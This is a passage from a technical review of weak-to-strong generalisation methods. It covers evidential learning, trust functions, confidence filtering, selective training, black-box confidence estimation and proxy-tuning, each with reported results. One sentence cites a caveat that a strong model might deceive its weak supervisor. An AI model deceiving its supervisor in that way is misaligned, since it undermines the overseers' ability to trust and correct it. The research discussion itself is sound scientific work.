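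Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) analyse both problems in general in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) summarises their theorems as showing that the first kind of loss has no unique best distribution, while the best distribution under the second collapses to a single point. Even with a regulariser, the second can produce a distribution that doesn't correctly describe the model's ignorance. Jürgens and colleagues conclude that these uncertainty measures are relative, so they may rank examples, but their absolute values aren't meaningful.

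Researchers continue to use evidential uncertainty estimates. *probly* (2026), which describes a software package, computes K/S in the usual way. It sets the regulariser's final weight to 1.0 for one image dataset and 0.01 for another, so an uncertainty of 0.3 may not mean the same thing on both. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism but defends evidential learning as a useful heuristic when regularisation and early stopping prevent the collapse. Even when the estimates are used only to rank inputs, they have a serious weakness. According to Gao and colleagues, the basic method often assigns low uncertainty to inputs unlike its training data, and a weak supervisor is most likely to lack the relevant knowledge on those inputs.

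### Combining several weak supervisors

Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, the method of Cui and colleagues, uses evidential learning to combine the labels of several weak models. The student produces the evidence, so K/S describes the student's uncertainty about how weak supervisors would label an example, and no supervisor has to report its own ignorance. Training works as follows:

1. Each supervisor gives a probability for every class.
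2. The student gives an amount of evidence for every class.
3. For each supervisor, the method computes the evidential loss as if each class in turn were the label, and weights the results by that supervisor's probabilities.
4. It adds up the losses for all supervisors, using fixed weights.
5. Optionally, it adds an evidential version of the auxiliary confidence loss, which brings in the student's own predictions.

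The classification test used the same science exam questions and student, Qwen-7B, as the earlier single-supervisor results. It used up to five supervisors, with accuracies of 68.5% to 73.1%. The researchers trained the supervisors on 5,000 true labels and had them produce weak labels for another 5,000 questions. The student reached 89.8% accuracy when trained on true labels.

There were two baselines. Simple averaging computes an ordinary loss for each supervisor's label and combines the losses. FlyingSquid estimates how accurate each supervisor is from the pattern of agreement among them, without true labels, and merges their answers into one soft label. The table gives PGR, averaged over the supervisors and three training runs:

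| | Three supervisors | Three, with the student's own predictions | Five supervisors | Five, with the student's own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 0.586 | 0.661 | 0.641 | 0.754 |
| FlyingSquid | 0.549 | 0.631 | 0.643 | 0.768 |
| Bayesian | 0.600 | 0.756 | 0.627 | 0.828 |

The best student of a single supervisor had a PGR of 0.714. With five supervisors and the student's own predictions, the Bayesian method beat both baselines in every run, by a little over one percentage point of accuracy. Without the student's own predictions it had no advantage, as one would expect, because its loss equals ordinary cross-entropy on the supervisors' soft labels plus a regulariser. The gain seems to come from how the method uses the student's own predictions, so it is weak evidence that the method measures ignorance well.

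Results on the slot-filling task described earlier were less clear. The PGR of 0.668 for completed labels came from the Bayesian method with five supervisors. The best version of simple averaging reached 0.606, and the difference is only about half its standard error. A third baseline pooled the supervisors' candidate answers and kept the one they jointly rated most likely. Its PGR fell from 0.43 with three supervisors to 0.04 with five, which Cui and colleagues suggest may be due to one poor supervisor. Keeping only one answer discards the disagreement between supervisors that would have shown the answer was doubtful.

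After this training, the student wrote several answers to each command, and the supervisors scored them. The researchers then trained the student to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest, allowing for a small share of these preferences being wrong. All three runs improved, and the average PGR rose to 0.705.

Disagreement among supervisors reveals ignorance only if they make different mistakes. On the science questions, two supervisors typically agreed about 75% of the time. Two supervisors with 71% accuracy and independent errors would agree on only 0.71² + 0.29² = 59% of questions. The supervisors therefore shared many mistakes, although Cui and colleagues take the 75% agreement as a sign that the models complement each other. If uncertainty were measured by disagreement, the supervisors would appear certain on the questions where they made the same mistake.

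### How the supervisor's calibration limits the student's

A student trained on soft labels learns the supervisor's confidence along with its answers. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who also ran the tests of reverse KL described earlier, state a theorem about how far the two models' calibration can differ. With two classes, where ECE is the expected calibration error, it says:

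|ECE(student) − ECE(supervisor)| ≤ √(1 − exp(−D))

Here D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(supervisor‖student). If the supervisor's calibration error is 0.05 and D is 0.0001, the student's error must be between 0.04 and 0.06. If D is 0.01, roughly the divergence between predicted probabilities of 0.75 and 0.69, the student's error can be anything from 0 to 0.15. The theorem is therefore informative only for a student that copies its supervisor very closely. It also means that a student can't be much better calibrated than its supervisor without disagreeing with it. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.30, D must be at least 0.09 for the student's error to be zero.

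The formula holds if the two models sort the examples into the same groups by confidence, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose two yes/no questions are equally common, and the answer is "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. A supervisor that gives "yes" 0.50 on both is perfectly calibrated. A student that gives 0.51 on the first and 0.49 on the second has a D of only 0.0002, so the formula limits its calibration error to about 0.014. Its actual error is 0.49, because the answer is always "yes" when it gives 0.51 and always "no" when it gives 0.49. This student is right every time, but its confidence is still close to the supervisor's. A strong student that surpasses its supervisor may become underconfident in the same way.

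Yao and colleagues tested the theory on harmlessness preferences with GPT-2 and Pythia models. Larger students had larger calibration errors. With longer training, the students' accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the supervisor's. The largest GPT-2 model became less accurate than its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which scored 90.95%. As supervisors improved, students became more accurate, but their calibration error first fell and then rose. A developer therefore can't assume that the training length or supervisor that gives the best accuracy also gives the best calibration.

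### Weighting, discarding or replacing a doubtful label

Once a developer has an estimate of how far to trust a label, there are several ways to use it in training. Suppose the supervisor answers "yes", the estimated chance that this is right is 0.6, and the student currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.2. The gradient on the student's logit would be:

| Treatment of the label | Gradient | Effect on the student |
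|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard label | −0.80 | Strong push towards "yes" |
| Hard label with weight 0.6 | −0.48 | Weaker push towards "yes" |
| Soft label of 0.6 | −0.40 | Push towards 0.6 |
| Discard the label | 0 | None |
| Use the student's own answer, "no" | +0.20 | Push towards "no" |

Weighting examples by confidence keeps all of them but depends on the exact confidence values. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (2026), a survey, notes that annotators may give the same example different confidence values because of personal biases, and that skewed values can make a classifier worse. If one supervisor assigns all its answers a confidence of 0.95 and another assigns 0.60, the first has over 1.5 times the influence even if both are equally accurate. Discarding the least confident labels requires only their ranking, so uniform overconfidence in a single supervisor does no harm.

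### Trust functions

*Trust Functions* is a method for discarding labels that predicts from the supervisor's internal activations whether each answer is correct. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, build it in these steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known answers.
2. A small neural network learns to predict whether each answer is correct, using the supervisor's last-layer activations at the final token it generated.
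3. The supervisor labels new questions, and the network gives each label a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains on a fixed number of the highest-scoring labels.

The network is cheap to train because the supervisor computes these activations anyway when it writes its answer. For multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, the researchers trained the network on one dataset and used it on five others. For mathematics they went from one collection of problems to a harder one, and for chess they used separate puzzles from the same source. Some of the results, in percent correct, were:

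| Task, supervisor and student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Supervisor's most confident labels | Most trusted labels | Same number of true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
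| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

On the knowledge questions, the trusted labels did significantly better than true labels in one of eight model pairs, and the difference was not significant in five. Uzunoğlu and colleagues call this near-lossless, but their "recovery" differs from PGR because it starts from the untrained student's performance instead of the supervisor's. In the first row of the table, random weak labels have a recovery of only 12% but a PGR of 0.83, because the untrained student was already so much better than its supervisor that its own PGR would be 0.81. Recovery is more useful here because it shows how much the labels contributed.

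Training on the supervisor's labels for trusted chess puzzles beat training on true labels for other puzzles, mainly because of which puzzles were chosen. Replacing the supervisor's moves on the trusted puzzles with the official solutions changed about 5% of the labels. The largest student then scored 43.6%, well above the 39.9% it reached with true labels for other puzzles. This was slightly lower than its score with the supervisor's moves, possibly because the supervisor's "wrong" moves were often stronger than the official ones, as rated by a chess engine.

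A developer who sees only the supervisor's probabilities can get part of the benefit. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt before measuring the supervisor's confidence, the most confident labels gave 77.9% for OLMo2, three points below the trust function, and 86.5% for Qwen3, less than one point below it.

Trust filtering can also be repeated, with each student supervising the next. On chess, a chain from the 0.6-billion-parameter model up to the 14-billion-parameter one ended at 48.2%, compared with 44.1% for a single step and 39.1% for the same chain without filtering.

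To decide how many labels to keep, a developer can test the scores on a small set of true labels from the new task. If n labels score above a threshold and a fraction r of them are wrong, the true error rate above that threshold is at most r + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With n = 500 and δ = 0.05, the added margin is 0.055, so guaranteeing at most 10% errors requires an observed rate of 4.5% or less. In one test with a 10% limit, the procedure kept 16.1% of the labels. The guarantee holds for a single threshold fixed in advance, and it weakens if the developer tries many thresholds and picks the best.

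### What filtering costs

All the students in these comparisons trained on the same number of examples, so the results don't show the effect of losing examples to filtering. The Qwen3 chess supervisor solved only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of its trusted labels were correct. If the unlabelled puzzles were about as hard as the test puzzles, at most about 7% of its labels could have been trusted. Chess puzzles are plentiful, but a developer who started with 4,000 examples would have fewer than 300 left at that rate.

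Heavy filtering also removes hard questions. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics question ten times and used the share of the most common answer as its confidence. On grade-school problems, filtering by confidence raised the accuracy of a Llama 3 student with 70 billion parameters from 75.2% to 80.3%, almost the same as with true labels. In a harder set with five difficulty levels, keeping only the questions on which all ten answers agreed lowered the average level from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of counting and probability questions from 10.8% to 4.3%.

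The labels became more accurate as the threshold rose, but beyond a certain point the students got worse. On 5,000 of the harder problems, a Deepseek student scored 20.0% with a threshold of 30% agreement, 17.6% with 40% and 16.8% with 50%. The best threshold varied between tasks, so finding it requires some true labels.

The chess experiments suggest that easier questions hurt strong students most. Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew puzzles at random but matched their difficulty to the trusted set, which was easier than average. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 22.1% to 24.8% but lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's from 38.1% to 35.9%. The trust function's cleaner labels more than made up for this loss. They could not do so if the labels were already fairly accurate before filtering, which fits Burns and colleagues' finding that strict confidence filtering helped only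 when labels were about 60% accurate.

Shi and colleagues recover some of the hard questions with a second round. They have the trained student answer each discarded question ten times and keep the answers it gives consistently. A fresh copy of the strong model then trains on the answers kept from each round. With a threshold of 30% in both rounds, the Deepseek student improved from 20.0% to 21.3%, compared with 20.1% for the model trained on true labels. The second filter is essential, since adding all the student's answers on the grade-school problems left accuracy unchanged in one of four settings and lowered it in the other three.

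### Letting the student use its own answer

Selective weak-to-strong training asks whether the student knows the answer, and uses the supervisor's label only if it doesn't. In the method of Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student first answers questions from a separate dataset with true labels. It then learns to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from whether its answers were right. On the new task, the method treats each question in one of two ways:

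- If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer.
- Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's soft label, slightly adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. The original label counts for 90% and its neighbours for 10%, so a label of 0.30 whose neighbours average 0.90 becomes 0.36.

The auxiliary confidence loss gives the student's own predictions the same weight on every question, whereas this method uses them only where they are likely to be right. Qwen-14B was the student in all the tests. With GPT-2 as the supervisor on reading-comprehension questions, the auxiliary loss made the student worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.11, while selective training reached 0.15. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, the PGRs were:

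| Training method | Science questions | Reading comprehension | Everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Learning P(IK) without using it to choose labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Selective | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

Selective training had the highest PGR on every task with both supervisors, but the third row of the table shows that choosing labels accounts for only part of its advantage. Learning P(IK) alone gave between one-third and three-quarters of the improvement over ordinary training. Learning it requires true labels from another dataset, which the competing methods did not use. On science questions, selective training beat the best competing method by only one percentage point of accuracy.

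The method depends on P(IK) being accurate on the new task. Lang and colleagues trained the predictor on school science questions and measured how well it separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't, on a scale where 50 is chance. It scored 89 on other science questions and 79 on reading comprehension, but 64 on a harder test of common sense and 48 on mathematics problems. When trained on those mathematics problems, it scored 69. Trust functions also became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved them to a task with a different format. Both methods therefore need true labels from a task fairly similar to the one that lacks them, and such labels may not exist when the student is more capable than any available judge. Lang and colleagues add that a strong model might deceive its weak supervisor, which would make P(IK) unreliable too.

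The methods also differ in the access they need:

| Method | Output needed from the supervisor | Access to the student | True labels, beyond those used to train the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong | Probabilities from several models | Weights | None |
| Filtering by confidence | Probabilities | Any form of fine-tuning | A few, to choose the threshold |
| Filtering by repeated answers (Shi and colleagues) | Text, ten answers per question | Any form of fine-tuning | A few, to choose the threshold |
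| Trust function (Uzunoğlu and colleagues) | Activations | Any form of fine-tuning | A dataset in the same format |
| Selective training (Lang and colleagues) | Labels | Weights | A dataset on a similar task |

Filtering happens before the student is trained, so a provider's fine-tuning service would be enough for the training itself, while selective training has to add a new output layer to the student. Trust functions read the supervisor's activations, so they suit a developer who runs a small open-weight supervisor. They could not be used with the human supervisors that weak models stand in for, because people have no such activations. Selective training could be used with human supervisors, since it needs only their labels.

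## What can be recovered when the supervisor returns only decisions?

A developer who sees only a supervisor's decisions can still learn something about its confidence, usually by sending more queries. Some methods estimate the probability the supervisor assigns to each class, which is what a soft label contains. Others estimate how likely the supervisor's answer is to be right, which equals the probability it assigns to that answer only if it is calibrated. Several only rank examples from least to most certain.

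### Asking the same question repeatedly

If the supervisor samples its answers, the share of "yes" among n repetitions estimates its probability p of answering "yes", with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Near p = 0.5, reaching a standard error of 0.05 takes 0.25/0.0025 = 100 queries per example, or 400,000 queries for 4,000 such examples. At p = 0.95, it takes 19 queries per example. Halving the standard error always takes four times as many queries.

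Sampling the supervisor's decision five times per example takes far fewer queries than precisely estimating p, its probability of giving a positive label, but the fraction of positive decisions can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. If p is 0.8, all five decisions agree about a third of the time, and the supervisor then looks certain about the example.

Training doesn't always require precise estimates of the supervisor's confidence, because the noise in sampled labels averages out over similar examples. If unlabelled questions are plentiful, it is therefore better to query the supervisor once on each of 100 questions than 100 times on one. Repeating a question is worth the extra queries when a method uses each example's confidence separately, as filtering and the reverse losses do.

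The frequencies also depend on the temperature T at which the supervisor samples. A developer who knows T can correct for it by raising the frequencies to the power T and rescaling them.

Repeating a query to a deterministic supervisor reveals nothing new. A classifier that always returns its most probable class gives the same answer 100 times, whether it assigns that class a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

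### Paraphrases and votes

Rewording the question can change the supervisor's answer even when repeating it doesn't. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe SPUQ, a method that measures how well the answers to several reworded versions agree with the original answer. Versions closer in meaning to the original question count for more. Suppose four versions have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and only the last changes the supervisor's answer. The confidence is then 2.6/3.2 ≈ 0.81.

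This number measures how stable the supervisor's decision is across wordings, which can differ from both the probability the supervisor assigns and its chance of being right. A deterministic supervisor that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.51 under every wording would always answer "yes" and so get a confidence of 1.

Several supervisors can also vote. Suppose three supervisors are each right on 70% of yes/no questions and make independent mistakes. A unanimous answer is then right 93% of the time and a two-to-one majority 70% of the time. If all three make the same mistakes, they are always unanimous but still right only 70% of the time.

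Voting can combine supervisors without their probabilities, which the evidential method requires. In tests by Cui and colleagues, the agreement-based method FlyingSquid did about as well as averaging soft labels. An extra voter may not need to be very capable. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues, who found that comparing a model's answer with a weaker model's gave useful information about its reliability.

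### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the supervisor how confident it is. It can give one number for its answer, or a probability for each of several answers. For the news item about the football club, it might write "business 0.6, sport 0.3, politics 0.1", which is a complete soft label from a single query. A developer can also convert phrases such as "I am not very sure" into numbers. In each case, the stated confidence may reflect a writing style the model learned in training more than its reliability.

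Wang and Zhang tested 24 black-box methods on two Qwen3 models (4 billion and 30 billion parameters), DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used 500 questions from each of four question sets, three open-ended and one multiple-choice. The multiple-choice results are closest to labelling. In the table below, the ranking score is the percentage chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50 is no better than guessing. Both scores are averages over the four models.

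| Method | Queries per question | Ranking score | Expected calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases converted into numbers | 1 | 74.6 | 19.9 |
| One number for the chosen answer | 1 | 75.8 | 17.3 |
| Probabilities for the candidate answers | 1 | 79.5 | 8.9 |
| The same, averaged over repetitions | 5 | 84.4 | 6.0 |
| Confidence in the top two answers, averaged over repetitions | 5 | 84.8 | 10.6 |
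| Spread of repeated answers (semantic entropy) | 5, plus 1 for the answer | 69.2 | 16.6 |
| An argument for each option, then a comparison | About 1 per option, plus 1 | 85.8 | 13.4 |

Asking once for a probability distribution worked better than asking for an answer five times and measuring the spread. One likely reason is that five answers can split in at most seven ways, which leaves many right and wrong answers with the same score. The top three ranking scores are close enough that their order could be due to chance.

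On the open-ended questions, the gap between stated confidence and repeated sampling was smaller. A single stated distribution scored 77.1 for ranking, SPUQ 77.6, and the best method based on plain repetition 78.3. Averaging five stated distributions raised the score to 82.5. Paraphrasing, which SPUQ uses, had no clear advantage over plain repetition. But the test also sampled the answers at a high temperature, so it doesn't show how well paraphrasing works with a deterministic supervisor.

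Small models were sometimes very overconfident, which matters for weak supervision. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the smallest model was right about 26% of the time. When it stated its confidence as a single number, its calibration error was 64 points, which suggests an average confidence of about 90%. Its ranking score was still 73, so these inaccurate confidences could still help to select labels. Asking for a distribution that included "none of the above" reduced the calibration error to 20 points, and averaging five such distributions reduced it to 8.

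Averaging can also make good confidence estimates worse. GPT-5-mini was right about 95% of the time on questions about a conversation, and the confidence it stated in a single response had a calibration error of 1 point. Averaging five responses raised the error to 11 points. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few inconsistent answers lowered the confidence too much.

Methods that return only an uncertainty score need a further step to turn it into a probability. The researchers set aside 50 questions with known answers from each dataset for this step. They did not train any students, so a high ranking score suggests that a method would be useful for filtering, but not that its output would work well as a soft label.

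### Distance to the decision boundary

A developer can estimate the supervisor's confidence by measuring how much an input has to change before the decision changes. For a linear two-class classifier, the logit is proportional to the input's distance from the decision boundary, so the distances determine every probability up to one unknown constant, which acts like a temperature. In a neural network, the logit can rise steeply in one region and slowly in another, so two inputs at the same distance from the boundary may have different probabilities.

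Wang (2021), in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model*, built soft labels for images from their distances to the decision boundary. To find the distance between a picture of a dog and the class "cat", the method searches along a line from that picture to a picture of a cat, repeatedly halving the interval in which the decision changes. Another version uses more queries to search along the boundary for a closer point.

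Let r(k) be the smallest distance found for class k, and let R be the sum of 1/r(k) over all classes except the one the supervisor chose. The method sets these logits:

- Chosen class: 1/R
- Any other class k: (1/r(k))/R²

A softmax then turns the distances into probabilities. Suppose the dog picture is 2 units from "cat" and 6 from "truck". At temperature 0.3, the value Wang used, the label is 0.76 for "dog", 0.22 for "cat" and 0.02 for "truck". If both distances were twice as large, the probability for "dog" would rise to 0.92.

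Measuring the distances in units half the size would have the same effect. The method therefore recovers an approximate ranking of the classes and of the examples, but not the supervisor's probabilities. It also fails with two classes, because R is then 1/r, both logits equal r, and every label is 0.5 for each class. Most language tasks in weak-to-strong experiments have two classes and would need a different formula.

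The results for three of the tests, in percent correct, were:

| Images | Teacher | Student, true labels only | With the teacher's actual soft labels | With distances between images | With refined boundary distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 10 classes | 91.63 | 90.21 | 90.82 | 90.86 | 91.45 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 79.30 | 77.28 | 77.81 | 77.66 | 78.30 |
| Flowers, 102 classes | 95.07 | 92.18 | 94.05 | 93.18 | 93.77 |

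Refined boundary distances beat the teacher's soft labels in six of seven comparisons using the same teacher and student. These results are somewhat inflated because Wang tried several query budgets and reported the best test accuracy. Distances between images, which require no queries to the teacher, gave between one-third and two-thirds of the improvement over true labels, so much of the benefit came from similarities in the data and not from the teacher.

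The simple search took about 100 queries, apparently per image, and the refined one took between 1,000 and 20,000. At 1,000 queries per image, 50,000 images would take 50 million queries. All the teachers were larger than their students, and the students also trained on true labels, which a weak-to-strong student wouldn't have. The search is also difficult to apply to text, because there is no straight line between two sentences to search along.

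### Signed distances

For two classes, the distance itself can be the label. Jiménez and Pujol (2026), in *Smoothing the Black-Box*, make it positive for one class and negative for the other, and train the student to predict the result. The sign of the student's prediction is its decision, and the size roughly measures its confidence.

Each label is ±(distance)^α, where the distance is from the input to the supervisor's decision boundary. Setting α = 0 gives an ordinary hard label, and α = 1 gives the full signed distance. Two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of the boundary have hard labels of −1 and +1, a difference of 2. Jiménez and Pujol prove that with α = 1, the labels of two inputs differ by at most twice the distance between them, so inputs 0.01 apart have labels that differ by at most 0.02. Small irregularities in the supervisor's boundary therefore have little effect on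 the student.

Estimating each distance separately can take thousands of queries, but nearby inputs can share them. For example, if 100 inputs share 1,000 surrounding points, the supervisor labels 1,100 points, or 11 per input. The estimates get worse as the number of input features grows, with an average error of 0.01 to 0.04 on tasks with two features and 0.28 to 0.50 on tasks with 30 or 60.

Jiménez and Pujol compared students trained on signed distances with students trained on hard labels, using a million artificial inputs. With α = 1, neural-network students trained on distances made 7% to 17% fewer errors on real test data than those trained on hard labels, but disagreed with the supervisor 4% to 8% more often. These are relative changes, so a 10% reduction would lower an error rate of 10% to 9%. With the α that gave the fewest errors in each case, they made 12% to 20% fewer errors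 and disagreed with the supervisor slightly less. A developer would need some true labels to find that α. Students built from decision trees benefited much less.

In some cases the student became more accurate than a supervisor that had overfitted its training data, much as in the analysis by Moniri and Hassani. Some students were also larger than their supervisors, but all were trained from scratch, so the experiment doesn't test whether signed distances can draw out abilities that a strong student already has.

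### Proxy distillation

A developer can also train an open model to imitate the closed supervisor and then use the open model's probabilities. Unlike repeated sampling, this may require only one answer per question, because the open model learns from many similar questions at once.

Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the proxy, and seven-billion-parameter models as students. They trained the proxy on 55% of about a million GPT-4 outputs and kept the rest for the students. The proxy learned to reproduce GPT-4's answers and to prefer them to its own. They then trained the students on GPT-4's text as hard labels and the proxy's token probabilities as soft labels.

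The soft labels had more weight when the proxy gave GPT-4's answer a high probability. The weight was 0.73 for an answer whose log probability was one standard deviation above average, and 0.27 for one that was one standard deviation below.

The average scores of the Llama 2 student on six benchmarks were:

| Student's training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's text only | 53.7 |
| GPT-4's text, with a proxy that had not learned to imitate GPT-4 | 52.8 |
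| Trained proxy as the only teacher | 53.8 |
| GPT-4's text and the trained proxy | 56.8 |

The proxy helped only after training to imitate GPT-4. This doesn't prove that it recovered GPT-4's probabilities, because the same training also made it better at the tasks. Chen and colleagues found that the two models' distributions still differed afterwards. Training the proxy to prefer GPT-4's answers may even move its probabilities further from GPT-4's, because it rewards favoring particular answers rather than matching how often GPT-4 gives each answer.

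If the proxy is more capable than a weak supervisor, training it on the supervisor's decisions is already weak-to-strong training with hard labels. The proxy may correct some of the supervisor's mistakes, and its soft labels then describe its own confidence rather than the supervisor's. A proxy about as capable as the supervisor would be more likely to preserve the supervisor's uncertainty, along with its errors.

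### Costs and tests compared

| Method | What it recovers | Queries per example | Deterministic supervisor? | Tested with a weak supervisor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Supervisor's probability | About 100 for a standard error of 0.05 | No | Yes, for filtering with ten answers per question (Shi and colleagues) |
| Paraphrases | Ranking | 5 in the evaluation | Yes | No student trained |
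| Stated confidence | Ranking, sometimes a usable probability of being right | 1 to 5 | Yes | No student trained |
| Votes | Ranking, or a probability of being right if the pattern of shared errors is known | 1 per supervisor | Yes | Yes (Cui and colleagues) |
| Boundary distance (Wang) | Ranking | About 100 to 20,000 | Yes | No, only larger teachers |
| Signed distance (Jiménez and Pujol) | Ranking | From about ten to thousands | Yes | No, students started from scratch |
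| Proxy distillation (Chen and colleagues) | Neither reliably, only the proxy's own probabilities | About 1 | Yes | No, only GPT-4 |

Stated confidence and votes are the most practical options with human supervisors. A person who sees the same question 100 times will remember the first answer, and nobody can label thousands of slightly altered copies of every example.

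## What if the strong model can be reached only through its outputs?

A developer who can't train the strong model can still use a weaker model to change the strong model's answers. If the strong model returns only text, the weaker model can label examples for the prompt or help choose among answers. If the strong model returns probabilities, the developer can add the changes that training made to a small model's logits to the strong model's logits, or correct the strong model's confidence afterwards.

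### Weak labels in the prompt

The simplest method is few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question. Burns and colleagues tested it on seven of their language tasks, with five examples per prompt. When the examples had true labels, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes, but on many tasks the largest models did about as well with prompting as with fine-tuning.

Accuracy was lower when a weak supervisor provided the five labels, and it improved with better supervisors. Small students did much worse when prompted with weak labels than with ordinary fine-tuning on them. The largest students did about as well with prompting, or better. Fine-tuning with the auxiliary confidence loss generally beat both methods.

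Five labels are too few for errors to average out. If a supervisor is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, all five labels are right in only 8% of prompts. The largest students did well anyway, which suggests that the examples mainly show them what the task is and that they answer from their own knowledge. Burns and colleagues suspect that seeing similar tasks in pretraining helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.

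A weak model can also write the start of the strong model's answer. In *Well Begun is Half Done* (2025), a small model tuned on human preferences writes the first few tokens of a reply, and a large untuned model continues from there. This requires an interface that lets the developer begin the large model's reply. The method doesn't help with labelling, because the first token of a label is usually the whole answer.

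*W2S-AlignTree* (2025) instead selects among the strong model's possible outputs by comparing how likely a small model is to write each one before and after tuning. If tuning makes the small model four times as likely to write reply A and half as likely to write reply B, the method ranks A above B. The paper proves that this ranking is correct if the small model's untuned and tuned distributions are proportional to a fixed power of the strong model's untuned and ideal distributions, respectively. But this amounts to assuming that tuning never makes the small model favour the worse reply, and weak supervisors do make such mistakes.

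### Proxy-tuning

Proxy-tuning makes the same before-and-after comparison for every token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, fine-tune only a small model and then compute each new token's logits as:

new logits = strong logits + tuned small logits − untuned small logits

Suppose there are two options. The strong model's logits are (2, 1), the tuned small model's are (1, 2) and the untuned small model's are (1.5, 1). The result is:

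(2, 1) + (1, 2) − (1.5, 1) = (1.5, 2)

This raises the second option's probability from 27% to 62%. Tuning moved the small model's logits 1.5 points towards the second option, and the formula moves the strong model's logits by the same amount. If the small model learned a mistake, the formula passes it on to the strong model, although it may not change the strong model's answer if that model is confident. With strong logits of (4, 1), the second option would rise only from 5% to 18%.

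If the developer has probabilities instead of logits, they multiply the strong model's probability for each token by the ratio of the tuned small model's probability to the untuned small model's, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The three models must share a vocabulary because the formula combines their scores for the same token.

Liu and colleagues steered Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with a tuned and an untuned model of seven billion. With general chat tuning, they report closing 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter model and its directly tuned version. Like "recovery" in the trust-function results, this figure starts from the untuned strong model, which here often failed to answer the question at all. Taking the tuned small model as the supervisor and the directly tuned large one as the ceiling, their scores, in percent, imply these PGRs:

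| Task | Tuned 7B | Untuned 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Directly tuned 70B | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, chat tuning | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 0.70 |
| Maths word problems, chat tuning | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 0.31 |
| Maths word problems, tuning on the task | 40.6 | 9.6 | 53.9 | 67.9 | 0.49 |
| Trivia, tuning on the task | 55.8 | 45.2 | 62.7 | 63.1 | 0.95 |
| Writing Python functions, code tuning | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 | 0.09 |
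| Python questions from a help forum, code tuning | 53.6 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 67.6 | −0.21 |

The results for code are poor because the large model added little to what the tuned small model could already do. Liu and colleagues suggest that more general pretraining doesn't help once a model has specialised in a field.

One advantage of proxy-tuning over direct tuning was truthfulness. On questions that invite common misconceptions, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model's answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% of the directly tuned model's. Direct tuning may overwrite some of what a model learned in pretraining, whereas proxy-tuning leaves the weights unchanged. The shift that proxy-tuning makes to the output probabilities seems to affect reasoning and style more than facts. In the maths solutions, it raised the probability of the chosen tokens by 0.131 on the left-hand side of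 equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it states the result.

In every row of the table, the tuned small model beat the untuned large one. An experiment with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent news is closer to weak supervision, because the small model was much worse than the strong one both before and after tuning. Liu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on news articles, which raised its accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Adding the shift to GPT-3.5's probabilities for the four options raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. The gain is statistically significant but probably an optimistic estimate, since the researchers had searched for articles relevant to each test question.

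OpenAI's interface returned only the top five log probabilities and couldn't continue a partial reply, so the experiment was limited to one-token answers. If a provider returns no probabilities but offers a logit-bias setting, a developer could in principle still use that setting to apply the shift to one-token answers. Longer answers would need a new request for every token.

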